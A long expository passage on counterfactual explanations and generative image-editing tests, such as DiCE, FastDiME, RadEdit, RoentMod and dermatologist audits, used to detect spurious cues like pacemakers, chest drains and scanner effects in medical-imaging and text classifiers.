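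A plausibility penalty also weakens what a developer can conclude from the result. Wachter and colleagues note that, with the distances they use, a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depends on race. This inference works because the distance penalizes every change, so the best solution includes only changes that help shift the prediction. But suppose a classifier ignores the marker, while opacity and marker rise and fall together in the data. An image with clear lungs and a strong marker is then unusual, so a strong enough plausibility penalty makes the search lower both scores. The marker then appears in the explanation even though the model does not use it.

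### A sufficient change is not a full list

A valid counterfactual proves that a particular change is enough to flip the prediction, but it does not list everything the model uses. Wachter and colleagues note that when a counterfactual leaves an attribute unchanged, this is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. In their law school example, the counterfactuals for the two Black students changed both race and the LSAT score, while those for the three white students changed only the LSAT score. Someone who saw only the white students' counterfactuals would have found no sign that the network used race.

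A rejected applicant may need to know only one change that would reverse the decision, but developers use explanations differently. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people from some twenty organisations that had deployed or studied explanation methods, and found that the main users were engineers checking models before deployment. One organisation used counterfactuals with a model that flagged errors in applications for Medicare, the American health insurance programme. These users need to know about dependencies that the smallest change might leave out. Barocas and colleagues similarly warn that an explanation built around the features that are easiest to change may conceal that the decision depended largely on race.

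The usual scores do not measure this omission. In the example with equal spreads, the counterfactual that lowers opacity by 1.8 leaves out the marker, but it flips the prediction, is the closest possible change and alters only one feature. It therefore scores as well as any counterfactual can on validity, proximity and sparsity, and it may also look entirely realistic.

A feature's presence in a counterfactual is also a poor guide to its importance, because changing a minor feature can be enough to flip the output when an input is near the model's threshold. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that outputs "yes" when 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5. If both features equal 1, the total is 0.55. Lowering *x*₁ to 0.88 flips the output, but so does lowering *x*₂ to 0.49, although *x*₂ has less than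 a quarter of the weight of *x*₁.

### Asking for several different counterfactuals

One remedy is to ask for several counterfactuals that differ from each other. DiCE searches for *k* of them together, *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, by minimising

(1/*k*) Σ loss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*′) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ *d*(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − λ₂ det(**K**)

The loss is zero once a counterfactual is safely past the decision threshold, so it does not push the counterfactual further. The last term favors variety among the counterfactuals. **K** is a table of similarities whose entry for *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ is 1/(1 + *d*(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)), and det(**K**) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

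DiCE averages the distance over the features instead of adding it up. In the X-ray example with equal spreads, the opacity change then has a distance of 0.9, the marker change has a distance of 1.0, and the two counterfactuals are 1.9 apart. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. If the required fall of 1.8 brings the loss to zero, two copies of the opacity change give a total of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.45, and one of each change gives 0.5 × 0.95 − (1 − 1/2.9²) ≈ −0.41. A lower total is better, so asking for two counterfactuals reveals the marker change as well as the opacity change.

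Counterfactuals have also exposed cues in real models. When Mothilal and colleagues applied DiCE to a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, one counterfactual for an African-American defendant changed only race. In tests on four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, even when it generated ten per case. They were farther from the original inputs than those from methods without a diversity term, because a more diverse set has to include larger changes.

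Random restarts, which Wachter and colleagues suggest for producing varied counterfactuals, don't help with a linear model because, as Russell points out, the objective has only one minimum and every run ends there. Russell's method forbids changes that earlier counterfactuals have used and searches again. Applied to a linear model of the law school data, it showed that the two white students with above-average predictions would have had below-average predictions if they had been Black. Only 6% of the people in the data were Black, so the objective heavily penalized a change of race. Russell notes that if the bias had been slightly weaker, the single-counterfactual method might never have revealed it for anyone.

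In a long list of counterfactuals, the later ones are less useful. On a credit dataset with 23 original features, the first counterfactual Russell's method produced for one applicant had three changes, and the last had thirteen. Toward the end, the method often kept a group of large changes that brought the applicant close to the threshold and switched minor features on and off. A minor feature in such a list may have had little to do with the result.

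*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes DiCE as well suited to healthcare because it balances proximity, diversity and feasibility. None of these properties guarantees that a set of counterfactuals covers every cue. Two counterfactuals were enough in the example because the model had only two features. With hundreds of features, a handful of counterfactuals can be valid, close and varied without any of them changing the marker.

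### Counting changes over many patients

Another remedy is to compute one counterfactual for each of many patients and count how often each feature changes. This can fail completely for the linear X-ray classifier, because each feature's product of weight and spread is the same for every patient. If every patient's opacity score can fall far enough to flip the prediction, even ten thousand counterfactuals will change only opacity and never the marker. Counting helps when patients differ in which changes can flip their prediction. For example, a patient whose lungs are already fairly clear has little opacity left to remove, so the search has to change the marker. In a neural network, each feature's influence can also vary between patients.

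Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues generated diverse counterfactuals and scored each feature by the share that changed it, averaged over different numbers of counterfactuals per case and then over many cases. One of their tests used a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital from 222 features: 13 triage measurements, 9 demographic details and 200 possible complaints. They compared the scores from DiCE with those from two common feature attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, on 200 patients. DiCE gave the most importance to the triage measurements, LIME to the complaints and SHAP to the demographic details.

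The disagreement shows that a developer's conclusions could depend heavily on the method. Nobody knew what the network used, so the disagreement does not show which method was right. The search also became less reliable as the researchers asked for more variety. Every counterfactual was valid when they requested one per patient, but only 68% were valid when they requested eight.

Counts can also misrepresent how much weight the model gives a feature. In the X-ray example, requesting two diverse counterfactuals per patient gives opacity and the marker equal scores, and a somewhat smaller marker weight could produce the same tie. The count measures how often the search changes a feature, which depends on the spreads and the reward for variety as well as on the model.

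A more direct approach is to let only one feature change and record how often the prediction flips. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues did this on a credit dataset with 20 features. Changing only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest produced valid counterfactuals less than half the time, while changing the features outside the top three almost always produced them. A model may still rely on a feature even if changing it never flips the prediction. If the marker score in the X-ray example can fall by only 1.5, removing the marker never flips this patient's diagnosis, but it lowers the log-odds by 1.35. A targeted test would detect this reliance because it measures how far the prediction moves.

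The explanation also depends on the algorithm. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset. The results varied so much that switching algorithms could bring any feature into the explanation. Even one algorithm can produce many counterfactuals for the same person, according to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). A developer who wants a model approved could therefore present only the counterfactuals that leave out the marker, and each would describe the model accurately. An outside reviewer would need to know how the developer chose the algorithm, the distance measure and the examples.

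### Cues that run through all the data

A counterfactual search limited to the range of the training data cannot change a cue that has the same value in every image, such as the effect of a single scanner. The cue's median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero, and adding patients whose images share that value does not help. A model can still come to depend on the cue, although a constant cue cannot correlate with the outcome and so is not a spurious correlation in the usual sense.

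Suppose every training image has a scanner feature equal to 1. In a linear model, the weight on this feature then has the same effect as the constant term. If both start at zero, gradient descent adjusts them by the same amount, and each ends up with half of the total. For a rare disease that total might be −3.0, or −1.5 each. At a hospital where the scanner feature is 0, every patient's predicted log-odds rise by 1.5, so the model predicts a risk of about 19% for a patient whose risk should be 5%. Counterfactuals confined to the original data would not have revealed this problem, because the scanner feature never varies there.

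A cue can also vary but accompany the disease in every available image. A model that uses the cue then makes the same predictions as one that uses the disease, so ordinary test scores cannot distinguish them. A counterfactual can distinguish them by showing the model a combination that never occurs in the data, but a strict plausibility requirement rules out such combinations. Under that requirement, the search changes the opacity and the marker together in every patient, and the counts for both reach 100%. To find out which one the model depends on, the developer has to change the marker and leave the lungs as they are, even if the result resembles no image in the dataset.

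## Testing a suspected cue by editing medical images

In a targeted test, the developer chooses one suspected cue, changes only that cue in many images and measures how much the model's predictions change. This tests the cue directly, whereas a search for the closest counterfactual can leave it out if a smaller change to something else is enough to alter the prediction.

### The steps of a targeted test

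Suppose a classifier *f* estimates the probability that a patient has an enlarged heart, and its developer suspects that it relies on pacemakers. The test then has four steps:

1. Collect chest X-rays and record which ones show a pacemaker.
2. Use an editor, a generative model that alters images, to remove the pacemaker where there is one and add one where there is none. The rest of each image should stay the same.
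3. Run the classifier on every original image *x*ᵢ and on its edited version *x*ᵢ′.
4. Average the differences between the two predictions.

Weng and colleagues, who ran the pacemaker study, calculate the average in two ways:

mean absolute difference = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ′)|

mean difference = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ′))

If editing lowers one patient's predicted probability by 0.12 and raises another's by 0.12, the mean absolute difference is 0.12 and the mean difference is 0. Weng and colleagues calculate the mean difference separately for images that originally had the cue and images that did not. If a classifier treats pacemakers as evidence of disease, its predicted probability of disease should fall when they are removed and rise when they are added. Random disturbance from the editing should shift predictions in both directions, so its effects should largely cancel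 out in the mean.

The test needs no diagnoses for the images, so it is useful at a new hospital where nobody has labelled them yet. It can also separate the effects of cues that occur together. If most patients with pacemakers also have a text marker on their X-rays, a fall in accuracy among patients who have neither could be due to the classifier using either cue. Removing only the pacemaker from the images shows whether the classifier uses it.

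### How FastDiME edits an X-ray

Weng and colleagues built an image editor called FastDiME. It uses a diffusion model, which is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. FastDiME first adds noise to the X-ray, which hides the details but preserves the general layout. It then removes the noise in 160 small steps. At each step, a second classifier that recognises pacemakers provides a gradient, the direction to change the pixels to make a pacemaker less likely. Another term in the calculation penalises differences from the original X-ray. FastDiME does not use the diagnostic classifier under test to edit the image.

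The pacemaker classifier works properly only on clean images, but the image is still noisy during the editing. An earlier method, DiME, ran the whole denoising process to the end at every step to obtain a clean image. FastDiME estimates one in a single calculation:

*x̄*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) *ε̄*) / √*ᾱ*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the noisy image at step *t*, *ε̄* is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and *ᾱ*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when there is more noise. On the same graphics card, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes to edit 1,000 face photographs, and FastDiME took 46 minutes. Speed matters because a targeted test averages over hundreds of images.

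FastDiME also confines the edit with a mask. It compares the estimated clean image with the original X-ray, marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold, and widens the marked area slightly. It then combines the two images:

result = *M* × edited image + (1 − *M*) × original image

The mask *M* is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it, so everything outside returns to the original. FastDiME applies the mask only in the second half of the process, because the early estimates are too blurred for a useful comparison. In a test on X-rays with pacemakers, the mask reduced the average pixel change by 17%. The pacemaker classifier's confidence fell by about the same amount with or without the mask.

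The mask is generated automatically and may cover more than the pacemaker. If the pacemaker classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with large hearts, edits guided by its gradient could also shrink the heart, and the test would attribute the effect of the smaller heart to the missing pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it could not use the disease to recognise pacemakers. FastDiME is designed for small objects, and editing a cue that affects the whole image, such as a scanner's contrast, would require different settings or another editor.

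### Results on models with known shortcuts

To check the test, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers that should depend on a cue to different degrees. For each cue, they assembled three training sets in which 100%, 75% and 50% of the diseased patients had the cue, compared with 0%, 25% and 50% of the others, respectively. The cue predicts the diagnosis perfectly in the most biased set and not at all in the balanced one.

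They did this for pacemakers paired with enlarged hearts, chest drains with collapsed lungs, and rulers photographed beside skin lesions with malignancy. The table gives the AUROC on new images with the same pairing as the training set and on balanced images. The last three columns show how the edits affected predictions for the balanced images.

| Cue | Diseased training cases with cue | AUROC, same pairing | AUROC, balanced | Mean absolute difference | Fall when cue removed | Rise when cue added |
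|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
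| Ruler | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ruler | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

For every cue, the mean absolute difference was largest for the most biased classifier and smallest for the balanced one. Larger and more modern networks showed the same trend. The test therefore ranks models correctly when the developer has several to compare.

A developer with a single model has a harder task, because no fixed threshold works for all cues. The mean absolute difference is 0.13 for the classifier that learned to rely on chest drains and 0.12 for the classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data, so a threshold that flags the first would nearly flag the second. The signed differences are more informative. They are close to zero for the balanced pacemaker classifier, so the edits must have raised some predictions and lowered others by similar amounts. For the classifier trained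 on 75% pacemakers, the mean absolute difference is only slightly higher, at 0.15, but removing the pacemaker lowers its confidence by 0.14.

The chest drain results show why the developer should both add and remove the cue. The most biased classifier's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced images, so it clearly depended on the drains. But removing them lowered its confidence by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. A developer who had only tested removing drains might have approved this model.

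The removal edits were probably too weak. In a separate evaluation of FastDiME, Weng and colleagues measured how much the prediction of the editor's own cue classifier changed after the cue was removed. The average change was 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for rulers and 0.22 for drains. A drain can cross much of the chest, and an editor may leave enough of it for the diagnostic classifier to detect. Weng and colleagues also had drain annotations only for patients with the disease. They labelled the remaining images with a neural network and kept its most confident labels, so some may be wrong.

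If the model's output changes little after an edit, it can mean either that the model ignores the cue or that the editor failed to change it. Before interpreting this result, a developer can run a separate cue detector on the edited images or have people inspect them.

### Ten levels of bias

A more recent experiment varied the bias in finer steps. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The planted cue was the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff usually X-ray patients from back to front, but often have to do it from front to back when a patient cannot stand.

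In the least biased training set, 17.9% of the back-to-front images and 9.9% of the front-to-back images showed an effusion. In the most biased set, the rates were 81.0% and 0.6%. Xing and colleagues then used an editor based on a causal graph to change the apparent direction of each test image. The classifier's yes-or-no answer changed for 11% of the images at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest.

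They also flipped the original images horizontally, shifted them slightly and altered their colours. These changes had about the same effect at every level of bias, so the biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to any change. Because this control did not use the generative editor, it can't rule out that the classifiers reacted to traces of the editing. But that seems unlikely to explain the results, since the reaction would have to grow with the planted bias.

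Effusions were already more common in one view than in the other, so the figure of 11% is not a clean baseline. The measurements were also noisy. In a second experiment, at the highest level of bias, an average of 59% of answers changed, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five training runs. The AUROC on real images declined as the bias increased, but stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten levels. A developer who saw only a score of 0.72 could not tell whether a shortcut or a difficult task caused it.

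### Editing the disease instead of the cue

Another approach is to remove the disease and leave the cue in place. If the classifier still reports the disease, it must be using something else. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier for collapsed lungs this way. The edits removed the collapse but kept the chest drain, as in a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain in. The classifier continued to report a collapsed lung because it had learned to detect drains.

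Removing the signs of a collapsed lung while keeping the drain is difficult because the two occur together in the editor's training images too, so the editor may erase both. RadEdit therefore uses two masks. A text instruction guides the changes inside an "edit" mask, and the editor restores the original inside a "keep" mask after every denoising step. The editor can make small adjustments outside both masks to avoid a visible border. The method assumes that the disease and the cue occupy mostly separate parts of the image, and someone has to supply the masks.

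In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) let an image editor make whatever changes would reverse the diagnosis, then checked whether it had changed a planted cue. As the cue, they drew a black dot with a nine-pixel radius at the centre of some chest X-rays from a pneumonia dataset. The paper reports that 90% of sick patients had the dot, but its image counts work out to 78% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones.

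The researchers trained one classifier in the usual way and another with a method called Group-DRO. Instead of minimising the average error, Group-DRO concentrates on the subgroup with the highest error, such as sick patients without the dot. This makes the dot much less useful as a shortcut. For each classifier, they trained an editor to turn "sick" images into "healthy" ones and the reverse. They then used a separate dot detector *d* to calculate

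|*d*(*x*) − *d*(*x*′)|

for each original image *x* and edited image *x*′. The average was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the Group-DRO classifier. In a second dataset, with real medical devices instead of dots, the averages were 0.76 and 0.22, although the device detector was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.82.

In the dot experiment, a counterfactual that erased the dot and left the pneumonia untouched scored about as well on the usual measures of counterfactual quality as one that cleared the lungs. The edited images were about equally similar to the originals for both classifiers, and the predictions changed by 0.91 and 0.96.

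This method still requires someone to name the cue and train a detector for it, although it does not have to edit the cue directly. Like any search for a small change, it can also miss a dot that the classifier uses only slightly less than the lungs.

### Checking real counterexamples first

Editing images takes time and can introduce errors, so it makes sense to look first at real cases where the cue and the outcome disagree. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) developed this idea for text classification models in *UNMASK*. In one task, the model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in the training data, but that association does not prove that a model uses the word to decide.

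UNMASK begins with a list of suspected cues, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For each cue, it collects the training examples that contain the cue but lack its usual label. For example, if the model relies on the word "never" to predict "contradiction", it should wrongly give that answer more often for these examples than for examples without the word. UNMASK drops any cue that fails this check and generates edits only for the rest.

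A language model then rewrites each selected text to remove the cue while preserving its meaning. Code checks whether the cue is gone, and a second language model checks whether the meaning is preserved. If either check fails, the first model tries again with feedback. UNMASK treats the cue as a shortcut if removing it causes a large enough and statistically significant drop in the predicted probability of the associated label.

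Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten cues on two widely used language models, and confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. In the dataset, the odds of contradiction were about ten times higher when one combination of words was present, but neither model passed the threshold for relying on it. A developer using only the dataset's statistics would have flagged that combination for both models.

They also ran the test on film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" go with a positive label because they express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 cues it could test. This is a useful check that the method does not flag every strong correlation, but a small effect was expected because an edit that preserves a review's meaning will usually replace one positive word with another.

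Human reviewers checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. But rewriting a sentence changes more than one of its properties, and UNMASK often removes several cues at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit on each cue's contribution.

The same screening could work for X-rays. A developer could check whether the classifier raises unusually many false alarms for patients who have a pacemaker but a normal heart. A high rate would not prove that the classifier relies on the pacemaker, since these patients may differ from others in many ways, but it would justify the effort of editing images. If the data contain no such patients, as in the most biased training sets of Weng and colleagues, the developer has to edit images without screening first.

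### Adding diseases to normal X-rays

The suspected cue can also be another disease. Many commercial and research models estimate the probability of a dozen or more findings from one X-ray. Sick patients often have several findings at once, so a model might learn to raise its estimate for pneumonia whenever it detects fluid around the lungs. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested four existing models for this kind of shortcut by adding one finding at a time to normal X-rays.

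Their editor, RoentMod, combines two existing generative models and needs no further training. The user supplies an X-ray and a short description of the finding to add. To test it, the researchers added each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays. A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist each rated 400 of the 800 results without knowing which finding the researchers had tried to add. They judged 93% to be realistic. In a second study that mixed edited and real X-rays, the figure was 97%.

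The readers found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of the images for six of the findings: enlarged heart, pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), pleural effusion, pneumonia, hernia and lung mass. They found emphysema in only 76% of the images that should have shown it and lung nodules in 70%, so the researchers left these two out of the later tests.

Two of the four models came from TorchXRayVision, a public software library. One was trained only on NIH images and the other on several datasets. The other two models, ElixrB and Ark+, were foundation models, which are large models intended for many tasks. Because the models use their probability scales differently, Cooke and colleagues converted each prediction to a percentile, its rank among the model's predictions for the whole dataset, and then calculated the median change in percentile after adding each finding.

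All four models gave higher estimates for findings that nobody had requested:

- Adding any of several findings raised ElixrB's predictions for pneumonia or pulmonary edema by 58 to 75 percentile points.
- Ark+ responded least overall, but adding a lung mass raised its predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.
- The TorchXRayVision model trained on several datasets responded strongly to four of the six added findings. The version trained only on NIH images responded less.

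A rise of 58 percentile points measures a change in a patient's rank among other patients, not a 58% rise in the estimated probability. Hernias are rare, for example, so a model may give most patients a probability close to zero. A tiny increase could then move a patient past thousands of others without coming near the level at which a doctor would act. The results show that the predictions respond to other findings, but not how many patients would be misdiagnosed.

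### Enlarged hearts that nobody requested

A more serious objection is that a model may have been right to raise its estimate for an enlarged heart, even in images where RoentMod was supposed to add something else. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of those images, and in 92% of the ones meant to show pulmonary edema. They also saw edema in 46% of the images meant to show only an enlarged heart.

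Edema often results from heart failure, so an enlarged heart could plausibly appear with it. The test, however, requires an image with edema and a normal heart. Cooke and colleagues removed edited images that looked unrealistic or contained an unrequested finding outside the eight they were studying. An enlarged heart was one of the eight, so they did not remove images in which it appeared unrequested.

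Using medians partly answers this objection. Suppose 40% of the images with an added hernia also show an enlarged heart, and a model responds only to enlarged hearts. Its predictions would stay about the same for the other 60%, so the median change would be close to zero. A large median rise would therefore need another explanation. This argument fails for edema, where nearly all the images showed an enlarged heart, and is weak where the rate is close to half. It also assumes that the readers noticed the unrequested findings, and they often disagreed about edema.

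Cooke and colleagues also compared each model's saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction, before and after the edit. They report that for the TorchXRayVision model trained on NIH images, the maps highlighted the added finding even when the model was predicting a different one. For example, if the map for a hernia prediction highlights an added lung mass, the model is probably not responding to an unnoticed hernia. This supports the shortcut explanation, but the reported result is for the TorchXRayVision model with the weaker response of the two. Cooke and colleagues cite evidence that some saliency maps look nearly the same after researchers replace a model's parameters with random numbers.

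They also compared the models' predictions with how often the readers had found each pair of conditions in the edited images. The readers' findings are a sensible reference because they count an enlarged heart as present even if nobody requested it. But this compares a median probability with a percentage of images, which need not match even for a perfect model. If 40% of the images show an enlarged heart, and a model gives those images a probability of 1 and the others 0, its median prediction is 0.

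Neither check rules out a response to the editing itself. The study compared real X-rays with images from a generative model, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edited images may contain subtle changes that readers cannot see. Passing normal X-rays through the editor without adding a finding would give a better baseline. The researchers could also repeat the analysis using only the images in which the readers saw the requested finding and nothing else.

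The evidence that these models use one disease as a cue for another is therefore good in some cases, such as Ark+'s broad response to lung masses, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is weakest for enlarged hearts and edema, which the image editor tends to produce together.

### Retraining on edited images

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUROC with that of the TorchXRayVision model trained only on real NIH images. The MIMIC-CXR images come from the dataset used to train the editor's X-ray generator, but neither the generator nor the new model was trained on CheXpert or PadChest.

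| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Pulmonary edema | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| Hernia | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.66 → 0.88 | Not recorded | 0.78 → 0.90 |
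| Lung mass | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.83 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 3% to 19% in internal tests, but its detailed results show gains of about 0.04 to 0.14 in AUROC on NIH images. For external tests, the abstract reports improvements of 1% to 11% for five of the six findings, which matches the PadChest results. The external gains were mostly modest, and pneumonia detection on CheXpert remained close to chance. Ark+, which was trained on much more real data, outperformed the retrained model on every finding in CheXpert.

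These gains do not prove that retraining removed a shortcut, because the new model and the TorchXRayVision model were trained differently, and the new one had far more training images. It would be fairer to train the same network twice, once with the edited images and once with the same number of other synthetic images.

When Cooke and colleagues repeated their test, the retrained model responded much less to unrequested findings, but it tended to underpredict a second finding when another was present. They attribute this to the edited training images, each of which was supposed to contain only one added finding. The model seems to have learned a new spurious correlation, in which one disease is evidence against the others. That could be dangerous for a patient with both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

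This tendency also makes the repeated test hard to interpret. If the model has learned to lower its other estimates whenever it detects an added finding, it will respond little to unrequested findings and so appear to have lost its shortcut. The model may also have learned to recognise the editor's images, because the same editor produced the images for training and testing.

Xing and colleagues avoided the second problem by using one version of their editor to produce training images and a separately trained version to test the result. At the highest level of bias, adding copies of the training images with the view reversed reduced the share of changed answers from 59% to about 12%. The AUROC on real images rose only from 0.70 to 0.71, so it barely reflected the large drop in the classifier's dependence on the view.

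## Finding a cue nobody suspected

A targeted test works only if the developer suspects the right cue. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular cue can search for any change to an image that alters the prediction, but the search returns only a changed image. Someone then has to notice what changed, name it and decide whether the model should be using it. A mistake at any of these steps can leave a spurious correlation undetected.

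### Naming and judging a change

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a system built by Google researchers that covers all of this work. It uses an editor called StylEx, which learns to produce realistic images that receive the same predictions as the originals. The system then changes one visual attribute at a time and keeps the attributes that most affect the classifier. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and other experts interprets the results.

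The researchers applied the system to eight prediction tasks that used photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina or chest X-rays. It found signs that doctors already knew, such as the spoke-like opacities of a cataract. It also found a cue that few developers would have thought to test for. A classifier for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, predicted lower levels for people with thicker eyeliner. Women wear more make-up than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so sex is a likely confounder.

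Another classifier predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, and one influential attribute was the apparent position of the collarbones. This position also depends on the direction of the X-ray beam. The researchers found that the racial mix in the dataset differed between the two beam directions in a way that matched the attribute. The edited images showed only that the collarbones had moved. The researchers had to know how hospitals take X-rays to connect this to the beam, and they needed other data to confirm the connection.

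The system also linked pale eyelid edges to higher predictions of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. This could be a real sign of illness, because earlier research had suggested a link between diabetes and disease of the glands in the eyelids. Eyeliner and pale eyelids appear in almost the same place, and the edited images don't show that one is probably a shortcut while the other may be a symptom. Lang and Cole-Lewis therefore treat the results as hypotheses for further study.

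### An audit by dermatologists

Alex DeGrave, who led the COVID-19 study described earlier, used a similar approach on skin cancer classifiers. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examined five classifiers, including two smartphone apps. The classifiers had to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

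For each photograph, an editor produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Reviewers compared these two versions with each other, so if the editor slightly blurred every image, for example, they would see no difference in blur. An earlier version of the editor could also change attributes that didn't affect the classifier, so the researchers changed its training to discourage this. They trained ten editors, one for each combination of the five classifiers and two image collections.

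Two dermatologists independently reviewed the pairs in a randomised, blinded study. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then recorded every attribute that differed. Together, the researchers and dermatologists examined thousands of edited images.

Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier. Dermatologists associate it with melanoma, and the classifiers nearly always treated it as a sign of melanoma too. The exception was a classifier called ModelDerm when it received dermoscopic images, which are close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm had not been trained on any such images. Some classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which DeGrave and colleagues consider potentially undesirable.

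The edited pairs revealed a dependence on colour balance, which a saliency map, or heat map, could not easily have shown because colour balance affects the whole image. A developer could now confirm the dependence by testing the model on colour-adjusted versions of the original photographs.

The number of times the dermatologists recorded an attribute only roughly indicates how much the classifier relied on it. The count also depends on how many photographs the attribute could apply to, what the editor tends to change and what a dermatologist can see. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that a barely visible change could have a large effect on a prediction. Nobody had a complete list of the cues these classifiers used, so the audit cannot show how many the dermatologists missed.

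### Planted cues that the user does not know about

Measuring how often people miss a cue requires models with a known shortcut and users who have not been told about it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested heat maps, concept activation and training-example ranking, but not counterfactuals. Concept activation measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user defines with example images, and training-example ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

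The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue accompanied one class. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

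They then compared explanations using three measures:

- The Known Spurious Signal Detection measure (K-SSD) compares the spurious model's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- The Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) compares the spurious and normal models' explanations of images without the cue. A high score means that these images give the user little reason to suspect the spurious model.
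- The False Alarm Measure (FAM) compares the two models' explanations of images with the cue. A high score means that the explanations could make the normal model look spurious too.

For heat maps, the researchers calculated these scores with SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. With the tag on hand X-rays, K-SSD ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four heat-map methods, so the maps highlighted the tag. But FAM ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, because the maps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it.

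The CCM scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ on images without the tag. But a developer with only one model has no normal model to compare it with, and its map may not look suspicious on its own.

All the heat-map methods struggled with blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, but testing other concepts gave no hint of the problem. Training-example ranking helped only if the user started with an image containing the cue and then noticed the cue in the top-ranked training images.

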